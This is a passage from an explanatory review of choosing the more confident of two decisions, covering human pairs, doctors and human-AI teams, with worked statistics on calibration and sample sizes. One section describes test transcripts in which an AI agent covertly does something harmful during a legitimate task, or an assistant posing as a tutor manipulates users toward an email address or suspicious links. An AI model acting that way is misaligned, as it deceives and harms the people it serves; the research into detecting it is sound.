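Koriat then used tasks with a deliberately large share of questions that most people get wrong. In one, people judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and in another, which of two shapes had the larger area. A further study used general-knowledge questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for all of these studies. "Better" and "worse" describe a member's score on the whole task, so the worse member can score slightly higher on one type of question.

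| Task | Better member | Worse member | Rule | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patch | 67.82 | 66.98 | 69.88 | 64.93 |
| Countries, area | 78.44 | 77.93 | 81.44 | 74.93 |
| Countries, population | 79.67 | 79.41 | 81.96 | 77.11 |
| Lines and shapes most people got right | 82.48 | 82.64 | 85.87 | 79.25 |
| Lines and shapes most people got wrong | 26.60 | 25.16 | 19.87 | 31.89 |
| General knowledge most people got right | 80.57 | 79.71 | 85.57 | 74.71 |
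| General knowledge most people got wrong | 23.08 | 22.69 | 19.23 | 26.53 |

On the lines and shapes that misled most people, choosing the more confident answer did worse than either member of the pair, and choosing the less confident answer would have worked best. The general-knowledge questions show the same pattern, but there the rule did worse than the better member by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

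Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in the answer most people would give, so confidence is a guide to the truth only when most people are right. In his self-consistency model, a person considers a small sample of cues, chooses the answer that most of them favour, and is more confident the more one-sided the sample is. People with similar experience draw their cues from the same pool, so many of them will think of cues that favour Sydney when asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

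Suppose each person considers three cues from the pool, 70% of which favours Sydney. Someone whose three cues all agree is right 7% of the time, while someone whose cues are split two to one is right 30% of the time. Overall, a person alone is right 22% of the time, and two people using the rule are right 16% of the time. If 70% of the pool favoured Canberra instead, the same process would make a person alone right 78% of the time and two people using the rule right 84% of the time.

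Whether the rule helps overall therefore depends on the mix of questions. On the lines and shapes, it gained 3.4 points over the better member of the pair where most people were right and lost 6.7 on misleading questions, where most were wrong. At those rates, the losses would cancel the gains if about a third of the questions were misleading. Using the rule only on the other questions would require knowing which ones are misleading, and Koriat later reported that people fail to spot them even after a warning that some are present.

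Litvinova and colleagues found that medical experts, too, were more confident the more they agreed about a mammogram or a spine X-ray, whether or not the majority was right, even though none of them knew the others' answers. When a single expert gave two different diagnoses of the same image months apart, taking the more confident one was better than choosing between them at random. On images that most experts got wrong, the rule did not cause the predicted harm and did about as well as the first diagnosis.

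The rule may have less effect within one person. When Koriat gave people the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.63, compared with 0.02 between the members of a pair. On items that most people got right, the more confident answer beat the less confident one by 2.7 points within a person and 6.6 points between two people.

### Discussion compared with the rule

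Two people who talk might notice that a question is misleading. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this in two experiments, each with 40 real pairs. One was on the lengths of lines and the other on geographical statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which is false. The members of each pair answered alone, then agreed on a joint answer.

Discussion made people less accurate on the misleading items, the ones most people got wrong. For the geographical statements, accuracy on these items fell from 34% alone to 21% together, while accuracy on the statements that most people got right rose from 79% to 89%. Both effects were larger than when Koriat took the more confident of the same people's individual answers. Discussion also raised average confidence on misleading items where the joint answer was wrong, from 72% to 80% for the lines and from 80%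 to 84% for the statements.

When the two members of a pair disagreed, the more confident member's answer prevailed in only 58% of cases about lines and 65% of those about geography, so the pairs weren't just following confidence. In about 10% of the cases where both members had given the same answer to a geographical statement, they abandoned it after discussion, which the rule cannot do. Koriat also cites experiments on reasoning problems, where a correct answer can be demonstrated. Groups tended to adopt the right answer even when the person who had it was less confident, so a good argument can outweigh confidence in such tasks.

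The rule did less well with these real pairs than it had with hypothetical ones. Even on items that most people got right, it scored 84%, below the better member's 86.5%. Koriat had not matched the members by ability this time, but re-pairing them by accuracy made almost no difference. Koriat suspects the rule did worse because each person answered only 16 or 21 items. With so few items, the higher scorer in a pair may partly have been lucky, which makes that score harder to beat.

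Bang and colleagues compared the rule directly with interaction, using the contrast task and 29 pairs of men who knew each other. Both members recorded an answer and a confidence on each of 256 trials. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them to decide for both, after seeing the other's confidence and, in 15 of the pairs, after talking. The results depended on the ratio of the less sensitive member's sensitivity to the other's:

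- **Above 0.8:** the rule did as well as interaction.
- **Between 0.6 and 0.8:** the rule still tended to beat the better member, but interaction did better.
- **Below 0.6:** the rule tended to do worse than the better member.

These points come from fitted trend lines, and individual pairs varied a good deal around them. But a break-even point of 0.6 is well above the 0.41 in the model of Bahrami and colleagues, which suggests that real confidence reports are less informative than the model assumes. Interaction was more robust, apparently because people learned how far to trust each other. The pairs more often sided with the member whose confidence had the higher AROC, Bang and colleagues' name for the AUROC. They learned the right answer after each trial, which would have helped them judge whose confidence was more informative.

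Standardising the confidences improved the rule slightly for pairs with a ratio above 0.6 and made it slightly worse for the others. Standardising removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes any difference in average confidence that reflects a real difference in ability. Bang and colleagues also tried taking the faster answer instead of the more confident one, and this beat the better member in only five pairs.

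### Independent medical diagnoses

Similar ability matters in medicine too. In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues tested the rule on doctors who had independently assessed the same cases. Their data included more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. They grouped the doctors on paper and compared the best doctor in each group with two methods: using the most confident doctor's diagnosis and using the majority's. Either method could beat the best doctor when the group's members were about equally accurate, but did worse when their accuracy differed too much. This held for groups of different sizes and for best doctors of different ability.

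A hospital often doesn't know who its best diagnostician is, and in that case it is fairer to compare a group with its average doctor. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* tested majority votes on spine images. It recommends combining opinions when the best diagnostician is unknown, because the groups generally beat their average member even when they didn't beat their best.

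Choosing the most confident person's decision is not always the best way to combine decisions. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of general practitioners. Adopting a group's most common diagnosis improved accuracy substantially over the average doctor's, while adopting the most confident doctor's diagnosis improved it only marginally. The doctors' confidence was related to their accuracy on written cases, but not when actors played the patients. However, voting can't settle a disagreement between only two doctors.

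### Replacing one person with an AI

Any two parties need similar ability for the rule to work, but this is harder to arrange when one of them is an AI. Koriat could choose each student's partner from a pool, whereas a clinic usually has one model and many clinicians. The rule might produce better decisions than the model alone when the clinician is excellent, and worse ones when the clinician is weak. Standardising confidence also becomes riskier. If a calibrated model is right 95% of the time and a clinician 75%, their average confidences differ by 20 points because their accuracies do. Giving them the same average would let the clinician overrule the model far too often.

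The reversal on misleading questions might not occur when a person is paired with an AI. It arises because people rely on the same cues, and a model's answers may depend on different ones. For example, current language models correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If a model gave that answer with 99% confidence and a person was 80% sure it was Sydney, the model's answer would be chosen.

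However, models learn largely from material people produced. A language model can pick up a popular misconception from its training text, and an image classifier trained on doctors' opinions instead of biopsy results can learn the mistakes that doctors share. The person and the AI would then often agree on the wrong answer, and the rule would keep it. When they disagreed, the one with the popular wrong answer might also be more confident, as in Koriat's pairs.

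Some evidence suggests that people and models make different enough mistakes that combining them helps. The German science news service idw reports that Zöller and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written medical cases and found that groups combining several people with several models were the most accurate. People and models could still be wrong together on a minority of cases, which an average over so many might not show. A clinic could check its own records for such cases by taking those that most of its clinicians got wrong and seeing whether the model was also wrong, and how confident it was.

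## What happened when one of the two was an AI?

Choosing the more confident decision helped when the person and the AI were equally accurate and the AI's confidence was informative. When the AI was much more accurate than the person, the gain almost disappeared.

### Partners of equal accuracy

In Nguyen and colleagues' robot experiment, each participant steered two simulated robots through a narrow doorway to a traffic cone. The robots differed only in how quickly they responded to the controls, usually by 20 to 100 milliseconds, and the participant had to say which had the shorter delay. Participants gave an answer and a confidence from 1 to 4, then saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could change their minds. Each completed 100 trials. The difference in delay shrank after two right answers in a row and grew after a wrong one, which kept everyone's accuracy near 70%.

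The researchers analysed 80 of the 100 participants, excluding people who scored below 65% or gave the same confidence in more than 95 trials. In *Is Confidence All You Need?*, a workshop paper on the experiment, Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) say that, as far as they know, this was the first time the rule had been used by a human and an AI.

The researchers simulated the AI rather than training a model to judge robots. They fixed its accuracy at 70% and drew its confidence from ratings that 100 other people had given while doing the task alone. When the AI was right about a difference of 60 milliseconds, for example, its confidence came from people who had also been right at 60 milliseconds. The good version of the AI, which 42 participants worked with, used ratings from people with an AUROC of at least 0.65. The poor version, which the other 38 worked with, used ratings from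 people with an AUROC of at most 0.55.

With the good AI, the rule was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the participants' own final decisions after seeing the AI's advice. Nguyen and colleagues also give the rule's accuracy as 74.95% with the good AI and 70.47% with the poor one. The rule's two figures for the good AI, 64.3% and 74.95%, must come from different sets of trials. The 64.3% and 60.2% almost certainly cover only trials where the participant and the AI disagreed, since people who score about 70% alone would be unlikely to drop to 60% overall with useful advice. The 74.95% and 70.47% are consistent with covering all trials.

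The two sets of figures are consistent if the person and the AI disagreed on about 35% of trials. If each is right 70% of the time, each is right in half of the disagreements. Settling 64.3% of disagreements correctly then raises accuracy on those trials by 14.3 points, so an overall score of 74.95% implies a disagreement rate of about 35%. On that basis, the participants' final decisions were right about 73.6% of the time overall. The rule therefore gained about 5 points over either party alone, but only about 1.4 points over letting the person decide with the AI's advice.

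The 64% is also close to what we would expect from the AUROC. If both parties use the confidence scale the same way, the AUROC equals the rule's chance of settling a disagreement correctly. People's AUROC averaged 0.65 on this task, and the good AI copied people whose AUROC was at or above that average.

With the poor AI, the rule scored 70.47%, about what either party would have scored alone. The researchers then paired the poor AI's answers with those of all participants who had faced the same difference in delay. In these pairs, the more accurate party scored slightly higher than the rule. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the poor AI was often highly confident when it was wrong, so the rule discarded correct human answers. They report a t statistic of −1.15 with 1,716 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.001, but a t of that size gives a p-value of about 0.25. One of the two numbers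 must be wrong, and if the t is correct, the difference between the rule and the more accurate party could easily be due to chance.

The AI's confidence also affected what people did with its advice. With the good AI, people changed from a wrong answer to a right one about four times as often as the reverse, while with the poor AI the two changes were almost equally common. A clinic would therefore need informative confidence from its AI even if it let its doctors decide.

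The rule also beat a bandit algorithm, which learned by trial and error whether to follow the person or the AI. The bandit was easy to beat because learning which of the two is more accurate overall helps little when both are right about 70% of the time.

The experiment favoured the rule in other ways too. The adaptive difficulty and the exclusions kept the participants close to the AI in ability. The AI's confidence came from human ratings on the same four-point scale, so a "3" meant much the same from either party. A real model might be right 90% of the time, or rate its confidence as 4 on almost every decision. The results show that the rule can work with a partner like the simulated AI, but stops working when that partner's confidence carries little information.

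### An AI well ahead of the people

Another experiment tested related methods with a real model, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Researchers collected answers from 420 lay people and studied combinations of these with the model's answers on 1,586 questions. The questions covered graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles, long stories and facts that people could look up. Some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The researchers left out another 300 factual questions because the model had already answered about 98% correctly.

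Three people answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The majority's answer usually counted as the human answer. Participants could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely only on AI, so some of the human answers may not have been independent of AI.

The researchers used 40% of the questions to recalibrate both parties by fitting a function that turns raw confidence into a calibrated probability. On the remaining 952 questions, this reduced the expected calibration error from 18.2 to 7.7 points for the AI and from 15.8 to 3.8 points for the people. Poor calibration was therefore not the main obstacle in what followed.

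The people's majority answer was right on 49.9% of the 952 questions and the AI on 68.9%. The two best combinations reached 69.3%, about four more questions than the AI alone. One used two cut-offs. The other, threshold plus comparison, adopted the human answer only if the AI's confidence was below a cut-off and lower than the people's. Depending on the variant, the final answer was the AI's on between 93% and 99% of questions. When the researchers used individual people's answers instead of majority votes, threshold plus comparison scored 68.8%, slightly below the AI.

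With threshold plus comparison and majority votes, three of the four extra right answers came from the factual questions and one from graduate-level science. All 12 of the factual questions that people got right and the AI got wrong, such as one about the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve, could easily be answered with a single search. The people could search the web, while the AI apparently answered from memory. The small gain may therefore come more from access to a search engine than from any difference in judgement, and giving the AI the same access could remove the gain.

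The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Adding these to the AI's score gives about 78%, the accuracy from always choosing correctly between the two. Given the two parties' accuracies, the AI was right and the people wrong on about 28% of questions. So when exactly one party was right, it was the AI about three times out of four, and choosing by confidence meant having to identify the exceptions. *Beyond Accuracy* describes the extreme case, in which the AI is the better choice even when its confidence is at its lowest. The best policy is then always to follow the AI, and the quality of its confidence makes no difference.

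Confidence was least useful on the transcripts of suspicious behaviour. The researchers tried 39 ways of measuring or recalibrating the AI's confidence, and all of them had an AUROC of about 0.5 on these 306 transcripts. The best reached 0.81 on a sample of 191 questions from across the test sets. Recalibration could not help with the transcripts, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

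In some of these transcripts, an AI agent carries out a legitimate task, such as managing accounts, and may also secretly be doing something harmful. People and the AI disagreed on about 60% of them. On the 64 in the test set, the people were right 42% of the time and the AI 58%, so the ceiling was about 80%. A coin toss is right on half of the AI's errors, so replacing the people with one would have given a ceiling of about 79%. This means a high ceiling can come from guesses as well as from knowledge. All the threshold variants that used unaided human answers scored exactly the same as the AI on these transcripts.

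On another set of transcripts, where an assistant posing as a tutor tries to manipulate the user, people and the AI did seem to know different things. People noticed social manipulation, such as the assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as learning materials. Sending each kind of threat to whichever is better at spotting it might therefore work where comparing confidences does not.

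### Trying the comparison where the AI is unsure

The researchers also tested the higher-confidence rule itself, comparing recalibrated confidences directly, but only on the 122 test questions where the AI was least certain. They report that, with majority votes, the rule improved results when people had worked unaided or had seen the AI's two most likely answers. It did not beat both parties when people had instead helped with smaller subtasks that the AI had devised. Their results tables give scores only for the variants with thresholds.

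On these 122 questions, the people's unaided majority answer was right 35.2% of the time (43 questions) and the AI's 37.7% (46). A single cut-off on the AI's confidence scored 40.2%, threshold plus comparison scored 41.8% (51), and the ceiling was 53.3%. Exactly one party was right on 41 questions. Threshold plus comparison chose correctly on 27 of them, while always following the AI would have been correct on 22.

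The results from those five extra questions are weak evidence. With majority votes, no difference between the methods was statistically significant. In a statistical model of the individual answers, the combination was significantly better than either party alone. But the same model estimated that people and the AI were about equally accurate on these questions, although people's raw score was 28% and the AI's was 38%. It is therefore hard to know how far to trust the model's other estimates.

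Confidence can be less useful simply because the rule is used only when the person and the model disagree. People and models tend to agree on easy questions, where a model is usually both right and confident. Those questions raise the model's AUROC across all questions, but the rule is used on the harder ones that remain. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 human experts worked with 16 AI agents. When the humans and the AI disagreed, the model's reported confidence was near chance at indicating whether it was right.

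The teams in those matches nevertheless did better than either the humans or the AI alone. The experts decided when to let an AI answer and which of its suggestions to accept. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. Experts can consider what a question is about and which agent is answering, whereas the higher-confidence rule compares only the two confidences.

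### Where people outperform an unsure AI

People can still help a more accurate AI if it is less confident on cases that people find easier. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in fact-checking, in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked both people and an AI whether each of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to users was accurate. Trained raters had supplied the correct answers.

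The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to search the web and assess evidence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%. This confidence was fairly well calibrated. The human verdict on each sentence was the majority of about five or six ratings, from a pool of 475 people.

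Jain and colleagues used a rule with a 62% threshold. This gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the people alone. The gain over the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.012).

All of the gain came from the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The people were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the full 1,918. The table compares these results with those of the GPT-5-mini experiment, using majority votes for the people in both.

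| Cases | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, all 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Fact-checking, 280 least certain | 71.3% | 60.5% |
| Mixed questions, all 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| Mixed questions, 122 least certain | 35.2% | 37.7% |

In both experiments, the AI's accuracy fell by about 30 points on the cases where it was least certain. In fact-checking, the people started only 7 points behind the AI and their accuracy fell by 9 points on those cases, so they became more accurate than the AI. On the mixed questions, they started 19 points behind and fell by 15, so they remained less accurate. The institution therefore needs both to know when the AI is likely to be wrong and to have someone who is more likely to be right on those cases.

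Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure its accuracy, which they acknowledge is a key limitation. The cut-off that does best on one set of cases usually does so partly by luck, so the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller than 1.6 points. But the exact cut-off may not matter much, because a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI.

When people from the same pool later rated the sentences again, the same cut-off gave 90.3%. This supports the method but is only a partial replication, because the sentences and the AI's verdicts were unchanged. Any luck in where the AI's errors fell would have carried over. The raters also had practice by then, and their average individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

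The human decisions used in this threshold rule were also more accurate than a single person's would be. Unaided raters in a separate group were individually about 67% accurate on the 280 sentences. At that level, handing those sentences to one person would have raised the AI's overall score by only about 1 point. An institution that can afford several raters per case may get better results with the same AI than one that employs a single reviewer.

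The raters had also stated their own confidence on a four-point scale, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but Jain and colleagues did not use these ratings in their analysis. The same data could provide a direct test of the higher-confidence rule, once someone has worked out what probability each of the four levels represents. Under that rule, some of the 280 sentences might go back to the AI because the people were even less sure than it was, and confident people might overrule the AI on some sentences above the cut-off.

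Jain and colleagues also showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations without its verdict. This helped the raters when the AI was right and did not harm them when it was wrong. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's under the same cut-off gave 91.3%. Part of the improvement may again have come from practice, since earlier participants could return.

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. This is a reason to collect the person's answer before showing them the AI's when using the higher-confidence rule. If the person has already adopted the AI's mistake, the two answers match and choosing the more confident one cannot correct it.

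People who are less accurate than an AI can also contribute in other ways. For example, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) tests fitted combinations of human and machine judgments on image classification and neuroscience forecasting.

### Unsure readings of medical images

Medical researchers have studied the opposite arrangement, in which an algorithm takes over when the human is unsure. In a 2020 melanoma study, researchers replaced dermatologists' low-confidence readings, about 27% of the total, with an algorithm's classifications. The share of melanomas found rose from 76.0% to 80.8%, and the share of harmless lesions correctly identified hardly changed, from 72.6% to 72.8%.

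The combination clearly did better than the dermatologists, but it may not have done better than the algorithm alone. When the researchers set the algorithm to find the same 76.0% of melanomas as the dermatologists, it correctly identified 85.0% of the harmless lesions. A more sensitive setting would have found more melanomas but raised more false alarms. If finding another 4.8% of the melanomas lowered the algorithm's score on harmless lesions by no more than 12 percentage points, using it for every reading would have been better than the combination. The dermatologists also worked in an artificial setting, without information about the patients.

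The later hospital study by Heinlein and colleagues offers better evidence that either the dermatologist or the AI can be the right one to follow. They compared dermatologists with their own AI model at each level of the dermatologists' confidence. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on other lesions.

| Dermatologist's confidence | Dermatologists | Model |
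|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.508 | 0.754 |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.761 |
| 3 | 0.662 | 0.767 |
| 4 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.899 | 0.820 |

The dermatologists did little better than guessing when they were least sure, while the model still did fairly well on those cases. When they were most sure, they beat the model by 8 points. Apart from ties, the higher-confidence rule would make the better choice at both extremes. The dermatologists' confidence was also weakly correlated with the model's, which is encouraging because it suggests that different lesions were difficult for each.

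When a dermatologist's confidence is in the middle of the scale, the rule's choice also depends on the model's confidence. The rule would choose a dermatologist with a confidence of 3 over a model with a confidence of 2, although the model was more accurate on average when dermatologists rated their confidence at 3. Whether that choice is right depends on how accurate the model is on the lesions where its confidence is 2. A full test would apply the rule to every pair of ratings and compare its results with those of the better party alone, counting missed melanomas separately from false alarms.

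### How many cases a test needs

Even a well-designed test may struggle to detect gains as small as these. Suppose that an institution wants to know whether the rule beats its AI. If only one of the two is right in a share d of all cases, and the rule's true gain in accuracy is g, the number of cases needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real gain of this size four times out of five.

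If the rule and the AI differ in correctness on 10% of cases and the true gain is 1.6 points, the institution needs about 3,060 cases to detect the gain. The two would differ on about 306 of these, with the rule right in roughly 177 and the AI in 129, so the rule would lead by about 49 cases (allowing for rounding). If the two were equally good, chance alone would typically give one of them a lead of about 17 or 18 cases. A true lead of 49 would stand out from this most of the time, but a lead of 20 or 30 would not.

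A study needs fewer cases to detect the same gain if the rule departs from the AI less often. Jain and colleagues could detect a gain of 1.6 points with 1,918 sentences partly because their threshold rule could change the AI's verdict on only 280 of them. The number of cases needed rises steeply as the gain shrinks, because g is squared. Detecting a gain of 0.4 points, as with GPT-5-mini, would take about 9,800 cases even if the combination was right and the AI wrong, or the reverse, in only 2% of them.

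The researchers in the GPT-5-mini experiment chose the number of questions based on the effect that Jain and colleagues found. They calculated that 1,500 questions would give 90% power, but the gain was only a quarter as large in percentage points, and recalibration used up 40% of the questions. They estimated their power to detect the observed gain at 5.4%. Their test would give a positive result 5% of the time if there were no gain, so it could barely distinguish a gain of that size from none. Their result is compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or a small loss.

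Nguyen and colleagues report 4,828 degrees of freedom when comparing the rule with human decisions, so they counted trials rather than their 80 participants. This can make the test look more precise than it is. Trials by the same person tend to resemble each other, because some people are consistently better at judging their own answers. A test that allowed for this would probably give a less extreme result, but the t of 8.5 in their main comparison could be much smaller without casting doubt on the finding.

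An institution can reduce the work by establishing the correct answer only in cases where the rule follows the human against the AI, because the test of Human Correction needs no others. With two possible answers, the example has 306 such cases, and at a gain of 1.6 points the human would be right in about 58% of them. The other 2,750 or so cases need no follow-up for this comparison, but the human and the AI still have to assess them to show where they disagree. A clinic that examines 60 suspicious lesions a week would need about a year to collect enough cases, and would have to start again if it replaced its AI model in that time.

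## How well does a person's stated confidence track being right?

People are usually more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, so their stated confidence gives the higher-confidence rule some useful information. But it also reflects personal habit and what they stand to gain from the number they give, and the rule treats all of it as evidence about the case.

### Hard cases and easy cases

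People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it arises because confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

Clinicians show the same pattern. In one experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) covers seven cases. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (2025), 127 physiotherapists diagnosed three virtual patients. The table compares the easiest and hardest cases in each study. For the physiotherapists, the comparison rests on the assumption that the most common diagnosis was correct.

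| Group | Right, easier cases | Right, harder cases | Confidence, easier cases | Confidence, harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internists | 55.3% | 5.8% | 7.2 out of 10 | 6.4 out of 10 |
| Dentists and dental students | 69.8% | 34.9% | 7.2 out of 10 | 6.3 out of 10 |
| Physiotherapists | 94.5% | 41.7% | 75.7 out of 100 | 62.6 out of 100 |

In every group, accuracy fell much further than confidence on the harder cases. If a rating of 6.4 out of 10 means a 64% chance of being right, the internists were 17 percentage points too confident on the easier cases and 58 points too confident on the harder ones. Only the physiotherapists showed clear underconfidence. The more confident internists asked for fewer further tests, which made them less likely to discover a mistake.

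These results come from very few cases, and researchers who choose a deceptive case will find overconfidence on it. When a question has only two answers, the confidence scale also produces part of the effect. Confidence starts at 50%, so a question that only 30% of people get right must show overconfidence of at least 20 points, while one that everybody gets right can only show underconfidence. That limit can't explain the internists' results, because they could choose any rating from 0 to 10.

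The hard-easy effect can make the rule less accurate than either party alone. Suppose half of a clinic's cases are hard and half are easy. A clinician reports 80% confidence on every case, but is right on 65% of the hard cases and 95% of the easy ones. A model's stated confidence is 70% on the hard cases and 90% on the easy ones, which matches its accuracy on each. Both are calibrated and right 80% of the time overall. The rule selects the clinician's decision on the hard cases and the model's on the easy ones, so it is right 77.5% of the time. Choosing the less confident decision would be right 82.5% of the time.

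### How much experts' confidence reveals

A clinician can be badly calibrated and still have a useful sense of which answers are doubtful. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma* (Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,445 assessments of facial lesions by 157 dermatologists and trainees. They correctly distinguished melanomas from other lesions 78.1% of the time when confident, 65.9% when uncertain and 61.4% when not confident. About 58% of the images did not show a melanoma, so the least confident answers were little more accurate than always answering "not melanoma". Among the dermatologists Heinlein and colleagues studied, accuracy differed even more between the highest and lowest confidence ratings.

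The rule also compares one party with another, so it matters that more confident people are only slightly more accurate. *Periodontal precision* (2025), a survey of dentists and students diagnosing gum disease, reports a correlation of 0.36 between a person's average confidence and average accuracy, so differences in confidence account for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was about the same among specialists (0.37) and weaker among students (0.16). Among the laypeople who predicted incomes in Li and colleagues' study, the correlation was 0.17 before they worked with the AI, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation.

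While working with the AI, 226 of those 270 laypeople reported more confidence in their own answers than their accuracy justified. The group was right on about 64% of the cases they judged without the AI's help.

### Personal confidence scales

Under the rule, two equally accurate clinicians can have completely different influence because one habitually reports higher confidence, regardless of the patient. Suppose each is right in 80 of 100 cases, but one reports 95% confidence and the other 70%. Both work with a model that reports 85% on every case and is right in 85. The clinic gets 80 cases right with the first clinician, who always overrides the model, and 85 with the second, who never does. If the model were right in only 75 cases but still reported 85%, the clinic would still get 80 right with the first clinician but only 75 with the second.

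Even perfect discrimination wouldn't change these choices if all of the first clinician's reports stayed above 85% and all of the second's below it.

How confident a person tends to be is stable over time and across cases. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, analysed the answers of 70 people who did a visual task on six days. People's average confidence on one day correlated with their average on another at more than 0.86, even when Rahnev used only 50 trials from each day. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* (2024) gives a similar figure for 110 volunteers who played a 100-trial game twice, typically two days apart. Dentists and students who were more confident than others about one oral lesion also tended to be more confident about the rest, with correlations of about 0.7.

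Discrimination is much harder to measure reliably. Rahnev tested 17 measures of it, including the AUROC. With 50 trials a day, the correlation between people's scores on different days was no higher than 0.39 for any measure. With 400 trials, the highest was 0.75. People's discrimination may vary from day to day, or people may differ so little from each other that noise hides the differences. Either way, a clinic could learn a doctor's usual level of confidence from a few dozen cases but would need hundreds to judge whose confidence is more informative. It would also have to compare doctors on equally difficult cases, because Rahnev found that the AUROC rises considerably as a task gets easier.

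Standardising people's confidence scales, as Koriat and Bang did, can improve calibration but not discrimination. Adding the same amount to all of a person's ratings, or stretching them, keeps the ratings in the same order, so the AUROC, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, doesn't change. If a clinician reports 95% on every case, rescaling still leaves every case with the same rating.

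Some differences in confidence between people are also informative. In a study by Cartocci and colleagues, dermatologists with less than a year's experience of examining lesions with a dermatoscope were confident in 28% of their assessments, compared with 64.5% for those with more than eight years. Experience made little difference to overall accuracy, and every experience group was right in between 76% and 80% of its confident assessments. A beginner's confident assessment therefore deserved about as much weight as a veteran's, and adjusting the ratings to give both groups the same average confidence would have hidden this.

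Rounding is a smaller problem than habitual differences in how people report confidence. Many people use only a few values on a scale, but rounding to the nearest 10% moves a report by at most 5 points, so it can change the rule's choice only when the two confidences are within 5 points of each other. If both are calibrated, the wrongly chosen party is then only slightly less likely to be right. A habitual difference of 25 points, like the one between the two clinicians, can make the rule choose a party that is much less likely to be right.

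### Recording confidence before the AI's answer

People's confidence changes when they learn what someone else thinks. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) had 16 pairs of men bet on their answers in a visual task, first alone and then together. The pairs bet more when the two had agreed and less when they had disagreed.

If a clinic asked for the clinician's confidence after showing the AI's answer, the same reaction would lower that confidence when the two disagreed, which is when the rule has to choose between them. The rule would then choose the AI's answer more often merely because the clinician had seen it. The clinician's confidence would also partly reflect the AI's evidence, so the rule would count that evidence twice.

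Li and colleagues measured how strongly people adopt an AI's confidence. The AI's confidence averaged 80.4%. When participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, their average confidence was typically 7.9 points away from that figure. In their final decisions, made after seeing the AI's answer, the gap was 3.0 points. Their confidence came closest to the AI's when their final decision agreed with it.

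Just being able to adjust a recommendation may make people more confident. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked people to predict students' mathematics results using recommendations. Those who could adjust the recommendations rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not, but the adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

Asking people for their confidence before they see the AI's answer doesn't completely prevent the AI from influencing it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants gave their own answer and confidence on each case before seeing the AI's answer to it. Their confidence still drifted towards the AI's average confidence over 40 cases, and most of the drift remained when they did another 40 cases without the AI. Confidence drifted just as much in the group that only watched the AI decide as in the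 group that used the higher-confidence rule.

The drift made confidence a poorer guide to who was accurate. The correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy fell from 0.17 to 0.06 while they worked with the AI, and to 0.03 afterwards, although changes this small could partly be chance. Under the higher-confidence rule, participants with larger calibration errors tended to reach less accurate joint decisions (a correlation of −0.43). Some of this correlation probably reflects ability, because if everyone reports similar confidence, the least accurate people will have the largest calibration errors.

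Telling participants after each case whether they had been right reduced the drift. Clinics often can't give this feedback quickly, since biopsy results take time. But they can hide the AI's confidence from clinicians, because the rule doesn't require clinicians to see it.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Under the higher-confidence rule, a person who only wants to win disagreements does best to report 100% confidence every time, because the rule doesn't penalize being confidently wrong. If the AI never reports 100%, that person decides every case, and the clinic learns nothing from their stated confidence.

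A clinic could discourage this by scoring the reports once the outcomes are known. Under the Brier score, a person who reports confidence r pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if right and r² if wrong. If their real chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

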